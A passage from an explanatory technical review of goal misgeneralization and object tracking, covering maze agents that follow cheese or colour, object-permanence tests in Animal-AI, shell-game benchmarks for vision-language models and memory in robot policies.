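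To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the numbers in all 11 with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore influence behaviour mostly through the position of the cheese, although the 11% shows that they carry some other information.

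The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting a single number, out of 32,768, to a high value. It often went to the matching part of the maze as if there were cheese there. To measure this, they removed the real cheese and calculated

$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t},$$

which is the typical probability of taking the right step on a direct path of $t$ steps to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Real cheese at the target worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Targets far from the route to the corner were the hardest to steer the mouse towards.

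A reader of the post by Turner and colleagues asked why they considered such a channel part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that a motivation has to be made of simple parts like this one, and that changing the cheese location that the agent represents is one way to redirect its pursuit.

Another of their experiments favours the reader's interpretation. The researchers recorded how the network's internal numbers changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change later made the mouse largely ignore the cheese, often as if it were hidden, but adding the change a second time did not make the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly. This would be expected if the change means "there is cheese here", which the network's internal numbers already represented. Subtracting it in another maze worked only if the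 cheese there was within about two squares of the same position.

A network can detect the cheese and still not go to it. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) reports that many channels near the end of the same network indicate which way to go. These channels pointed along the path to the cheese when it was in the training region, but often pointed to the corner when it was outside that region.

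These experiments show that changing the apparent position of the cheese can redirect the mouse, at least near the corner. Because the edits did not change the cheese's colour or shape, they do not show which features the network uses to identify cheese, and the channels might respond to anything yellow.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues tested the role of appearance in a second maze game, in which the goal was a yellow diagonal line at a random spot, so the agent had to find it by looking. They then replaced the line with two new objects, a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the only path to it. It seemed to have learned to pursue yellow things rather than lines.

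Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When visible, the objects were one to four pixels in size.

If we leave out the levels where the gem disappeared and assume the agent always reached the gem when the line was invisible, it would have needed to choose the gem in only 78% of the other trials to reach 89% overall. That is still a preference for the gem, but a weaker one.

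Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the game, with a five-by-five maze, no dead ends, pure colours and objects that stayed visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they were able to train more than 1,000 agents.

An agent heading for one object may step on the other by accident. To measure how often this happens, the researchers put an agent in a maze with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. An agent that reaches one object first in 80% of episodes may therefore have no interest in the other. If it does so in more than 80%, it is probably avoiding the other object.

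### Seeing through one colour channel

The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. A few had no preference but could still navigate well.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The change should have made no difference if the agents had been following yellow.

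The explanation is that each pixel is made up of three numbers, one each for the red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow has red and green at full strength and blue at zero. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both, and its reward is the same whichever it uses. The table shows what each channel contains when the background is black.

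| Channel | Yellow line (training) | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Bright line | Bright line | Nothing | Bright gem |
| Green | Bright line | Nothing | Bright line | Bright gem |

An agent that relies on the green channel goes to the yellow gem because it cannot detect the red line. It may be unable to tell yellow from green, even though it appears to prefer yellow.

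To test this explanation, the researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, those that preferred the green line were relying on the green channel and should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, and one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other ($R^2 = 0.56$).

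Colour channels therefore explain much of the original result, but not all of it. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel but prefers the line is presumably using shape as well. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if shape influenced its choices more than colour did.

Another result doesn't fit the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, so the line was visible only in the red channel. A yellow line looks identical in that channel, so they expected these agents to choose it over a red gem. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers say they cannot explain why. Some of these agents chose a red line over a blue or green one more than 80% of the time, possibly because they treated the other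 line as a wall. If so, they might have avoided the yellow line because it contains green.

The researchers trained a further 512 agents on a white line to look for rare behaviour. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when the two lines on offer were pure red, green or blue. All 512 agents were trained with the same procedure and reward. A researcher who trained only one agent could have got an unusual one and taken its goal to be typical.

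### Twelve objects and 276 choices

Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history. The goal in their mazes was a cross, plus, diamond or ring, in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible objects. They trained one agent on each object for three million steps. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training.

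Each test maze held two objects. The researchers added the colour green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, to make 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent 100 times on every pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

To check that the choices were consistent, the researchers gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and predicted

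$$P(\text{A before B}) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it would prefer in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but the effect depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. One trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, probably because the walls were black too.

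Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither brought any reward in the second stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, which limited how much it learned to value new ones. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more after the second stage than before it, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

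### Latent policy gradients

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a small model that simulates training using ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. They call the method *latent policy gradients* because it applies the usual rule for improving a policy to a few hidden ("latent") variables.

The model describes each object by a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a one for "red", a one for "cross" and zeros elsewhere. The value of an object is

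$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $w$ holds the ten latent variables and $S$ is a table of fixed numbers that determines how easily the agent learns about each feature. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $p = \sigma(V(\phi))$.

Training on a goal object $g$ increases

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards some randomness, which stops the value from growing forever, and $\tau$ sets its strength. The model repeatedly changes $w$ in the direction that increases $J$ fastest:

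$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau V)\,p\,(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi_g.$$

The changes stop when $V = 1/\tau$. By then, the value of any other object $\phi'$ has changed by

$$\Delta V(\phi') = \frac{\phi' \cdot K\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot K\phi_g}\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - V_{\text{old}}(\phi_g)\right), \qquad K = SS^{T}.$$

The term in brackets is how far the goal's value still has to rise. The fraction measures how similar the other object is to the goal, so a goal's value spreads to objects that resemble it. The numbers in $K$ come from the agents' behaviour, so they reflect which objects the network treats as similar, and a person might judge similarity differently.

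Brown and Young fitted a single set of 57 numbers ($\tau$, a starting value for $w$ and the 55 free entries of $S$) to 298 agents. Of these, 190 had trained in other ways, mostly with a second, worthless object in the maze.

### Training on a red cross, step by step

With the fitted numbers, an untrained agent gives red a value of −1.113 and the cross shape a value of −0.270, so a red cross is worth −1.383. The agent would reach a red cross 20% of the time. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so training stops when the red cross's value reaches $1/0.698 = 1.433$, a rise of 2.816.

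The entries of $K$ determine how the two features share this rise. They are 4.516 for red with itself, 8.882 for cross with itself and −0.414 for red with cross. The denominator of the fraction is

$$4.516 + 8.882 + 2(-0.414) = 12.570.$$

Red therefore gains

$$\frac{4.516 - 0.414}{12.570} \times 2.816 = 0.919,$$

and the cross shape gains

$$\frac{8.882 - 0.414}{12.570} \times 2.816 = 1.897.$$

The shape receives about two thirds of the increase, although it appeared with the colour in every training episode. The table shows the same calculation for other training histories, rounded to two decimal places.

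| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.27 | −0.65 | −1.38 |
| Red cross | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 | 1.43 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 2.43 |

The agents in the second and fourth rows would collect red crosses equally well, since both give them a value of 1.43. But the agent in the second row mainly values crosses, while the one in the fourth row mainly values red things. The fourth-row agent already valued red when it started on the red cross, so the cross shape had less value left to gain. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. For example, a rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

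The model also reproduces the difference between crosses and diamonds. It predicts that an agent trained on a red cross, when choosing between a blue cross and a red diamond, will choose the blue cross in 82% of the cases where it reaches either. An agent trained on a red diamond, when choosing between a blue diamond and a red cross, should pick the red cross 55% of the time. This preference for red is in the right direction, but weaker than the strong one Brown and Young observed.

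They measured the model's errors using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its predictions and the agents' choices, where zero is perfect. The model scored 0.151, against 0.368 for guessing that every outcome is equally likely, and it did almost as well on training histories it had not been fitted to (0.153). A version that used only the last stage of training scored 0.204, while a version that used every stage but not their order scored 0.153, nearly as good as the full model. Order clearly matters for some agents, such as those in the last two rows of the table, but it accounts for little of the overall variation.

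### One value per feature or one per object

The model assumes that an object is worth the sum of its colour and its shape. If so, four objects must satisfy

$$V(\text{red cross}) + V(\text{blue diamond}) = V(\text{red diamond}) + V(\text{blue cross}).$$

An agent that wants only red crosses would break this rule. If a red cross is worth 2 to it and each of the others is worth −2, the left side is 0 and the right side is −4. To describe such an agent, a researcher has to give each combination of colour and shape its own value.

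Brown and Young calculated how well each kind of description could do at best by fitting values directly to each agent's choices, instead of predicting those values from its training.

| Description | Values per agent | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0 | 0.368 |
| A value for each feature | 10 | 0.125 |
| A value for each object | 24 | 0.092 |

Assigning values to features achieves 88% of the improvement in fit that assigning values to objects does. Most of what these agents pursue is therefore a sum of separate features. Some of the remaining 12% may be noise, because the description with object values has more free parameters and so always fits the same data at least as well.

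One comparison suggests that combinations of features matter. Brown and Young tried a simplified model in which training on one feature could not affect the value of another. Its error on held-out training histories was 0.179, which fell to 0.164 when they added terms for pairs of features. The full model, which allows features to affect one another but has no terms for pairs, had a lower error than either, at 0.153. A model with both would give a fairer test, but they did not include one in their comparison.

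The experiment can distinguish attachment to a single feature from attachment to a combination of features, but it can't show attachment to an individual object. Even if an agent needed a separate value for every object, its value for "red cross" would apply equally to any red cross. These agents also have no memory, so they could not have kept track of a particular one.

### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

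The agents in the yellow-line experiment mostly followed colour, while Brown and Young's mostly followed shape. Brown and Young cite earlier evidence that convolutional networks, which they used, tend to classify images by shape. But Langosco and colleagues used convolutional networks too, so this tendency cannot explain the difference on its own.

The size of the objects is a more likely cause. A line that covers two pixels hardly has a shape, but its colour is visible whenever the line is. Brown and Young drew each object in a 16-by-16-pixel square, which is enough to tell a cross from a ring. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek made both shapes visible, and most of their first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so size is not the whole explanation.

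The choice of colours also matters. Yellow shares one colour channel with red and another with green, so an agent could appear to prefer yellow because it could not see the alternative. In Brown and Young's mazes, the colours may instead have made an agent seem to follow shape. The walls were black, so the floor must have been another colour. If it was white, a red cross and a blue cross would both have appeared as a dark cross in the green channel, and an agent that relied on that channel could not have told them apart. This is only a guess, but changing the floor colour would test it.

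"Shape outweighs colour" is also an average over the particular shapes and colours that Brown and Young chose. In their fitted model, the strength of each feature is its entry with itself in $K$:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Diamonds are weaker goals than red or blue, and black lowers the average for colours. If the researchers had tested only red and blue diamonds, they would probably have concluded that colour outweighs shape. A thin line may also be a weak shape.

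Chance could also account for some of the difference. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, so their result for crosses after one stage of training without distractors comes from three agents, one in each colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone could change an agent's preference. A researcher could find out which of these causes matters most by training many agents of each network type in the same maze and varying object size and floor colour separately.

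## Pursuing an object that is hidden or shuffled

An agent without memory has to act the same way in situations that look the same. If a ball has dropped out of sight into one of three identical cups, the agent will pick the right cup a third of the time on average, however long it trains.

A memoryless agent can do better at finding a hidden ball if something still in view shows where the ball is. If only one wall in a room is large enough to hide the ball, the agent can learn to go behind large walls. It can also turn towards the ball while the ball is visible, so that it is already facing the right way when the ball disappears and only has to walk forwards. A test of whether agents pursue hidden objects therefore has to remove these cues, or include a memoryless agent to show how well an agent can do with the cues alone.

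### Cups, holes and a rolling ball

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, included a memoryless agent. They ran their tests in Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena where an agent earns reward by reaching green and yellow balls and has to avoid red "death zones". The tasks came from O-PIAAGETS, a large battery of object-permanence tests for that arena, and were of three types:

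- **Cup task.** A ball falls into one of three walled areas, and the agent climbs one of three ramps to get it. The ramps lead in but not out, so the agent has only one choice.
- **Grid task.** From the top of a large ramp, the agent sees a ball fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. It then has to drop into the same hole.
- **Chick task.** The agent cannot move while a ball rolls from the centre of the arena to one side and behind a wall. The design comes from an experiment with day-old chicks.

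Each type also had control versions with nearly the same layout, but with transparent walls, shallow holes or missing walls, so the ball stayed in view. Basic tasks tested whether agents could reach a visible ball, climb a ramp or go round an obstacle.

The researchers trained ten agents, five with PPO, which adjusts a policy directly, and five with Dreamer-v3, which also learns a world model. Within each group of five, the agents trained on different sets of tasks. The researchers compared them with agents that moved at random and a hand-written, rule-based agent that had no memory. The rule-based agent approached a ball if it saw one, moved away from red zones, and went round walls. The artificial agents attempted 4,202 tasks, 1,830 of them with a hidden ball. Thirty children aged four to seven played 51 of the same tasks with a hand-held controller.

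The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by the comparison groups and four of the ten trained agents. PPO 3 and Dreamer 3 trained on all the basic and control tasks, Dreamer 1 on the basic tasks only, and Dreamer 4 on the basic tasks plus 300 control tasks and 300 hidden-ball tasks.

| | Basic | Cup, visible | Cup, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
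| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Rule-follower | 98.5 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| Random agents | 34.4 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| PPO 3 | 37.4 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 44.2 | 3.7 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |

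Hiding the ball made no significant difference to the children. None of the ten trained agents passed more than about 7% of the hidden cup tasks, 6% of the hidden grid tasks or 25% of the hidden chick tasks.

### Turning out the lights

An agent could pass every hidden cup and grid task by going to the spot where it last saw the ball and searching from there. It would need to remember that spot, but not to represent the ball as still existing.

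Some of the chick tasks rule this strategy out with a blackout. The lights go out while the rolling ball is still midway between the two sides of the arena, and when they come back on, the ball is behind a wall. To find it, the agent has to extend the path the ball was taking or work out that only one of the walls could be hiding it.

The chick tasks also have a shortcut, because an agent that always goes behind the largest wall will pass many of them. That rule doesn't help in the cup task, where the three walls are equally wide, or in the grid task, which has no walls. An agent has to do well on all three types of task before either shortcut becomes an unlikely explanation.

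An overall score can hide the difference, as Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) found in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. One of their two teams invented 30 agents with specified strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on O-PIAAGETS. The other team saw only the results and tried to infer each agent's abilities with a statistical model that related success to task features, such as how long the ball was hidden and how many places it could be in.

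The second team described about three quarters of the agents correctly. It was good at spotting agents that had object permanence but failed for another reason, such as trouble with ramps. But two of the 30 agents were imitators that went to where they had last seen the ball, and the team credited both with object permanence. The imitators' strategy failed only in chick tasks, which made up 36 of the 586 tasks with a hidden ball, and both imitators passed more than 90% of the whole battery. Voudouris and colleagues used a similar mix, with 126 chick tasks among 1,830, and give one score for all the hidden chick tasks, with and without a blackout. The rule-follower passed nearly half of these with no memory, so a moderate score on them is weak evidence of object permanence.

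### Failing with the ball in view

Low scores are also hard to interpret, because most of the trained agents did badly even when they could see the ball. Dreamer 3 passed none of the hidden cup tasks, but it passed only 1.2% of the visible ones, so its score of zero is not evidence about whether it has object permanence. It also failed more than 80% of the basic tasks, although it had trained on all of them. Agents trained only on the basic tasks did much better on them, so later training may have overwritten what the other agents had learned.

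A rough calculation can separate finding the ball from getting to it. Suppose an agent passes a share $v$ of the visible tasks. If it moves just as skilfully when the ball is hidden but picks one of $n$ hiding places at random, it should pass about

$$h = \frac{v}{n}$$

of the hidden ones. For the rule-follower in the cup task, this gives 41.8/3, or 13.9%, close to the 11.5% it achieved. The children passed 60.8%, about four times what guessing would give them.

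The grid task is the best test of Dreamer 3, which passed 70.4% of the visible versions, about as many as the children. If the three numbers of holes were equally common, the average chance of guessing the right hole, $1/n$ for $n$ holes, would be 0.153, so an equally skilful agent choosing holes at random would pass 10.8% of the versions with the ball out of sight. Dreamer 3 passed only 5.7%, perhaps because it often went to no hole at all. This result is much better evidence of a failure to pursue hidden objects than its score of zero in the cup task. But Dreamer 3 had trained on the shallow holes and had never met a deep one, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop.

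Dreamer 4 passed the chick task 25.4% of the time, compared with the 13.3% expected from guessing between the two possible sides. But it had trained on some hidden-ball tasks, and the rule-follower also beat its own guessing rate, passing 48.6% of the time compared with 34.2%. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence, at least with these training schedules. They don't say whether the PPO agents had any memory. Without it, the agents could have passed most of the hidden tasks only by luck.

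### Remembering which box

Three years earlier, *Towards mental time travel* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2021) had reported training agents that reliably found hidden objects. An agent faced three identical boxes. An object jumped out of each box in turn and went back in, and then the lids closed. The agent had to turn its back on the boxes before it was told which object to find, so it couldn't use the direction it was facing as a reminder.

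Success depended on the kind of memory the agents had. Agents with an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, did not learn even the shortest version. Agents with a transformer memory, which can look back over a fixed stretch of recent steps, learned the short version slowly but stayed close to chance when 30 seconds passed after each object appeared. The researchers' own design learned both versions. It divides the past into chunks, stores a summary of each, compares the current situation with the summaries, and looks in detail only at the chunks that match best. To learn these tasks, the agents also needed a second training objective of reconstructing what they saw and heard at each step.

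These agents pursued a hidden object specified by the instruction. But the boxes never moved, so the agents only had to go to the box where the object last appeared, and the researchers rewarded them for this task throughout training. Agents can therefore learn to use a remembered location when the memory and the training suit the task. A researcher would have to move the boxes after the lids close to find out whether an agent can follow the object itself.

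### Asking a model where the ball is

Researchers have hidden or shuffled objects mainly in videos shown to vision-language models. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) put 1,503 questions to 230 models. The questions cover 12 abilities, ordered by the age at which children acquire them in Piaget's theory. Permanence, continuity and perceptual constancy come early, while tool use and mechanical reasoning come late.

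People did well on all 12 abilities. The models did significantly worse on the early abilities than on the late ones, and increasing model size improved performance less on the early abilities, or not at all. Li and colleagues infer that models answer the harder questions well without the basic knowledge that people rely on to answer them.

A failure on permanence could also have another cause. In one of the benchmark's templates, somebody hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups. A model that loses track of the cup will give the wrong answer even if it represents the ball as still existing. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, which matters because newer ones are much better at this game.

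*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, March 2026) separates tracking a cup from picking it out in a single frame. It begins with the cup games in the Perception Test, an existing benchmark of real videos. Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on these 189 clips, but in many of them the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, so a model could find the right one without tracking it. On the 107 clips without such clues, Gemini-3-Pro scored 36%. On the 65 of those with exactly three cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%, compared with 33% for guessing.

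Liu and Lee then built VET-Bench, a set of 100 computer-generated videos with no such clues. Half show a ball under one of three identical cups, and half show a playing card turned face down among two others. Each video has five swaps and lasts about 12 seconds. From one frame to the next, no object moves more than half the distance between objects, so a viewer can always match each object to the nearest one in the following frame. All the models they tested scored close to a third.

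Most of the models answered almost perfectly without swaps, but accuracy fell steeply after a single swap and soon reached chance. These near-perfect scores don't show object permanence, because a model only has to report where the ball is in the opening frames. As with the imitators in Animal-AI, naming the object's last visible location works until the object moves unseen.

Gemini-3-Pro failed even on videos with no swaps, for a different reason. It often described the ball's starting position correctly and then described a series of swaps that never happened. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the start of the video, the model's answer was nearly always right.

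### Why shuffling needs many steps

The ball's final position depends on the order of the swaps. Suppose the ball starts under the left cup. If the left and middle cups swap, and then the middle and right cups, the ball ends up on the right. The same swaps in the opposite order leave it in the middle. The straightforward way to follow the ball is to apply each swap to the result of the one before.

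A transformer, the type of network behind most of these models, has a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer at once, it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps, however long the video is. Liu and Lee prove that tracking $k$ identical objects is $\mathrm{NC}^1$-complete for any fixed $k \ge 5$, which makes it one of the hardest problems in $\mathrm{NC}^1$. Problems in this class can be solved in a number of sequential steps that grows slowly with the length of the input. Transformers with fixed depth belong to the class $\mathrm{TC}^0$, in which the number of sequential steps does not grow. Most complexity theorists believe that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathrm{NC}^1$. If so, no transformer that answers directly can track five or more identical objects through videos of every length. Writing out intermediate results removes this limit, because the model goes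 through all its layers again for each word it writes.

The theorem does not explain the scores on VET-Bench, which has three objects and only five swaps. The models also guessed when there were two cups, although a fixed-depth transformer can in principle solve that case by computing whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later showed that a model can solve games this short by answering directly. Liu and Lee had trained a small model on 500 videos using only the final answers, and it learned nothing. Ye and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to name the ball's position after every quarter of a second of video. It then answered all 100 VET-Bench videos correctly with a single word each, but it scored 37% on games with 16 swaps.

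Ye and colleagues examined the model's layers to see where it ran out of steps. About every two additional swaps, the layer where the ball's position first became readable moved one attention layer deeper. After about ten swaps, the position was not readable in any layer. They then changed the attention layers so that each could read its own earlier output, which let the network carry the position forward in time. The new version, RecurrentVLM, scored 91% on the 16-swap games, although it had trained on cup games of at most eight swaps.

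Another experiment tested whether the stored position determines the network's answer. Halfway through one shell game, the network's recurrent memory was replaced with the memory from another game. In 98% of cases, the network's later answers matched the other game.

### Writing down the path

Liu and Lee's remedy was to have a model write out the ball's path. Molmo2, an open model, can already track an object and list its coordinates every half second, but when asked where the object ended up, it answers without doing so. Liu and Lee fine-tuned it for about three minutes on 300 synthetic text examples, each with a list of coordinates followed by an answer. It then scored 91% on VET-Bench. Most of its remaining mistakes came from confusing one cup with another, which showed up as a jump in the coordinates.

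Some newer general-purpose models solve the short games without special training. The table combines results from Ye and colleagues with those in *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The real videos are the 107 Perception Test clips without visual clues.

| Model | How it answers | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Real videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | After reasoning | 34% | 40% | – | 36% |
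| Molmo2, fine-tuned | After writing the path | 92% | 90% | 70% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | After reasoning | 94% | 96% | – | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 | After reasoning | 100% | 100% | – | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | After reasoning | 96% | 100% | 34% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | After reasoning | 84% | 92% | 78% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | Directly | 30% | 26% | 32% | – |
| RecurrentVLM | Directly | 100% | 100% | 91% | – |

GPT-6 Sol shows the effect of intermediate steps most clearly, because it guesses when it answers directly and succeeds when it reasons first. Reasoning is not always enough, however. Claude Opus 5.5 was almost perfect with five swaps but at chance with 16. The fine-tuned Molmo2 dropped to chance on real videos, so its success depended on how the synthetic ones looked. GPT-6.1 is unlikely to have memorised the real clips, because it still scored 91% when Yang and colleagues mirrored them. The open models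 they tested without special training, from eight families, scored 22% to 40% on VET-Bench.

### Knowing where the ball is and going there

In a shell game, the question specifies which object matters. A model that answers correctly has tracked one object among identical copies, which the yellow-line and maze agents could not do. But its answer doesn't show what it would head for if it controlled a robot. The rule-follower in Animal-AI, by contrast, pursues every ball it can see but has no information about a ball it can't see.

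Even when a model has information about an object, that information may not affect the model's behavior. Yang and colleagues built a system that follows the cups with separate tracking software. The system asks a vision-language model which cup the ball went under, then tells the model in writing where that cup ended up. With only this text, a small version of Qwen3-VL answered every VET-Bench cup game correctly. When the researchers also showed it the video of the shuffle, its score fell to 38%, although the text still gave the correct position.

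A robot policy built on a vision-language model could have the same weakness. It might correctly say where the cup is but reach somewhere else, because the part that produces movements doesn't use that information. To test for this, a researcher would have to ask the robot where the cup is, have it reach for the cup in the same scene, and compare its answer with its movement.

### What memory adds to a robot

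Many vision-language-action models keep no record of earlier images, so they have the same problem as the memoryless agent. In *MemBodied*, Pala, Majumder and colleagues (2026) added a memory to one such model, $\pi_0$, and recorded which decisions changed.

The memory is a set of matrices that link situations to what happened in them. Leaving out some details, each matrix $S$ changes after a burst of movement according to

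$$S_t = \alpha S_{t-1} + \beta\,(v_t - \alpha S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

Here $k_t$ is a "key" that stands for the situation, and $v_t$ combines what the robot did with what it saw next. The gate $\alpha$ controls how much the matrix keeps, and $\beta$ controls how strongly it changes. If both are 1 and the key has length 1, multiplying the new matrix by $k_t$ gives exactly $v_t$, so a similar situation later will bring back what happened in this one. The matrices stay the same size no matter how long the task lasts. Because new entries can overwrite old ones, the system also keeps a compressed copy of the first image.

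Pala and colleagues tested both versions 50 times on each of five simulated tasks in which the current view does not give the robot enough information to decide what to do. Average success rose from 6.4% to 50.0%. On three tasks with a real robot, it rose from 3.3% to 26.7%. On a standard set of tasks where the robot can see everything it needs, the version with memory scored 95.1%, compared with a published 94.2% for $\pi_0$.

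They also went through the simulated recordings by hand to find where the two versions diverged:

| Decision | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a block to the wrong one of four pads | 37 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| Chose the correct one of two identical blocks | 20 of 40 | 50 of 50 |
| Pressed the "finished" button too early | 41 of 50 | 19 of 50 |

In the first task, the robot moves a block from its pad to the centre, presses a button and then has to put the block back. With or without memory, it moved the block and pressed the button every time. Without memory, it then favoured certain pads. That preference alone would have produced about 14 correct returns, and the robot made 13. With memory, it chose the right pad 37 times but completed the task only 20 times, mostly because it stalled over the front pad without releasing the block. The success rate alone would therefore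 understate how often it headed for the right pad.

The memory's contents also seem to guide the robot's choice. When the researchers carried the matrices over from one attempt to the next, success on this task fell from 40% to 18%, as would happen if the robot sometimes acted on the previous attempt's pad.

The task with two identical blocks comes closest to requiring the robot to pursue an individual object. The robot starts with one block on the middle mat and another on a side mat. It moves the middle block to the empty side, presses a button, and then has to move the other block to the middle. By then the two blocks look the same, so the robot can tell them apart only by remembering which one it moved. Without memory, the robot took the left-hand block in 37 of the 40 attempts in which it moved a block.

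Neither block moves between the button press and the choice, so the robot can succeed by remembering a side instead of a block. A researcher could test which one it remembers by sliding each block to the other's side while the robot watches, before it reaches. If the robot still goes to the remembered side, its memory is helping it pursue a place rather than a particular block.

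## Robots that reach for the training location instead of the object

A robot can reach for the wrong spot even when its target object is in plain view. If the object was in the same place in every training example, the robot may have learned to reach for that place, as the mouse in the first maze game learned to go to the corner. Several teams have reported this behaviour in vision-language-action models (VLAs) since October 2025. In one model, $\pi_{0.5}$, part of the network locates the object in its new position, but the arm usually goes to the old one.

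### Learning from demonstrations

Most VLAs learn from recorded demonstrations, each pairing camera images $s$ and a written instruction $\ell$ with the movements $a$ that completed the task.

Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, describes two main families. Some VLAs output movements as a series of discrete symbols, one at a time, the way a language model outputs words. Others, including $\pi_{0.5}$, start from random movements and refine them in several small steps, using a method known as *flow matching*. During training, flow matching blends the recorded movements $a$ with random ones $a_0$,

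$$a_t = (1-t)\,a_0 + t\,a,$$

and the network learns to predict the velocity $a - a_0$, which leads from the random movements to the recorded ones. The best possible prediction is an average:

$$v^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\,a - a_0 \;\big|\; \text{blend},\ \text{step},\ \text{images},\ \text{instruction}\,\big].$$

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that if the instruction almost determines the recorded movements, this average hardly changes when the network ignores the layout of the scene. A network that looks up a familiar movement for "pick up the cup" then fits the recordings about as well as one that finds the cup. This is the same underspecification as with the coin at the end of the level.

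A simplified policy makes the problem concrete. Suppose it reaches for the point

$$\hat x = w\,x + (1-w)\,x_0,$$

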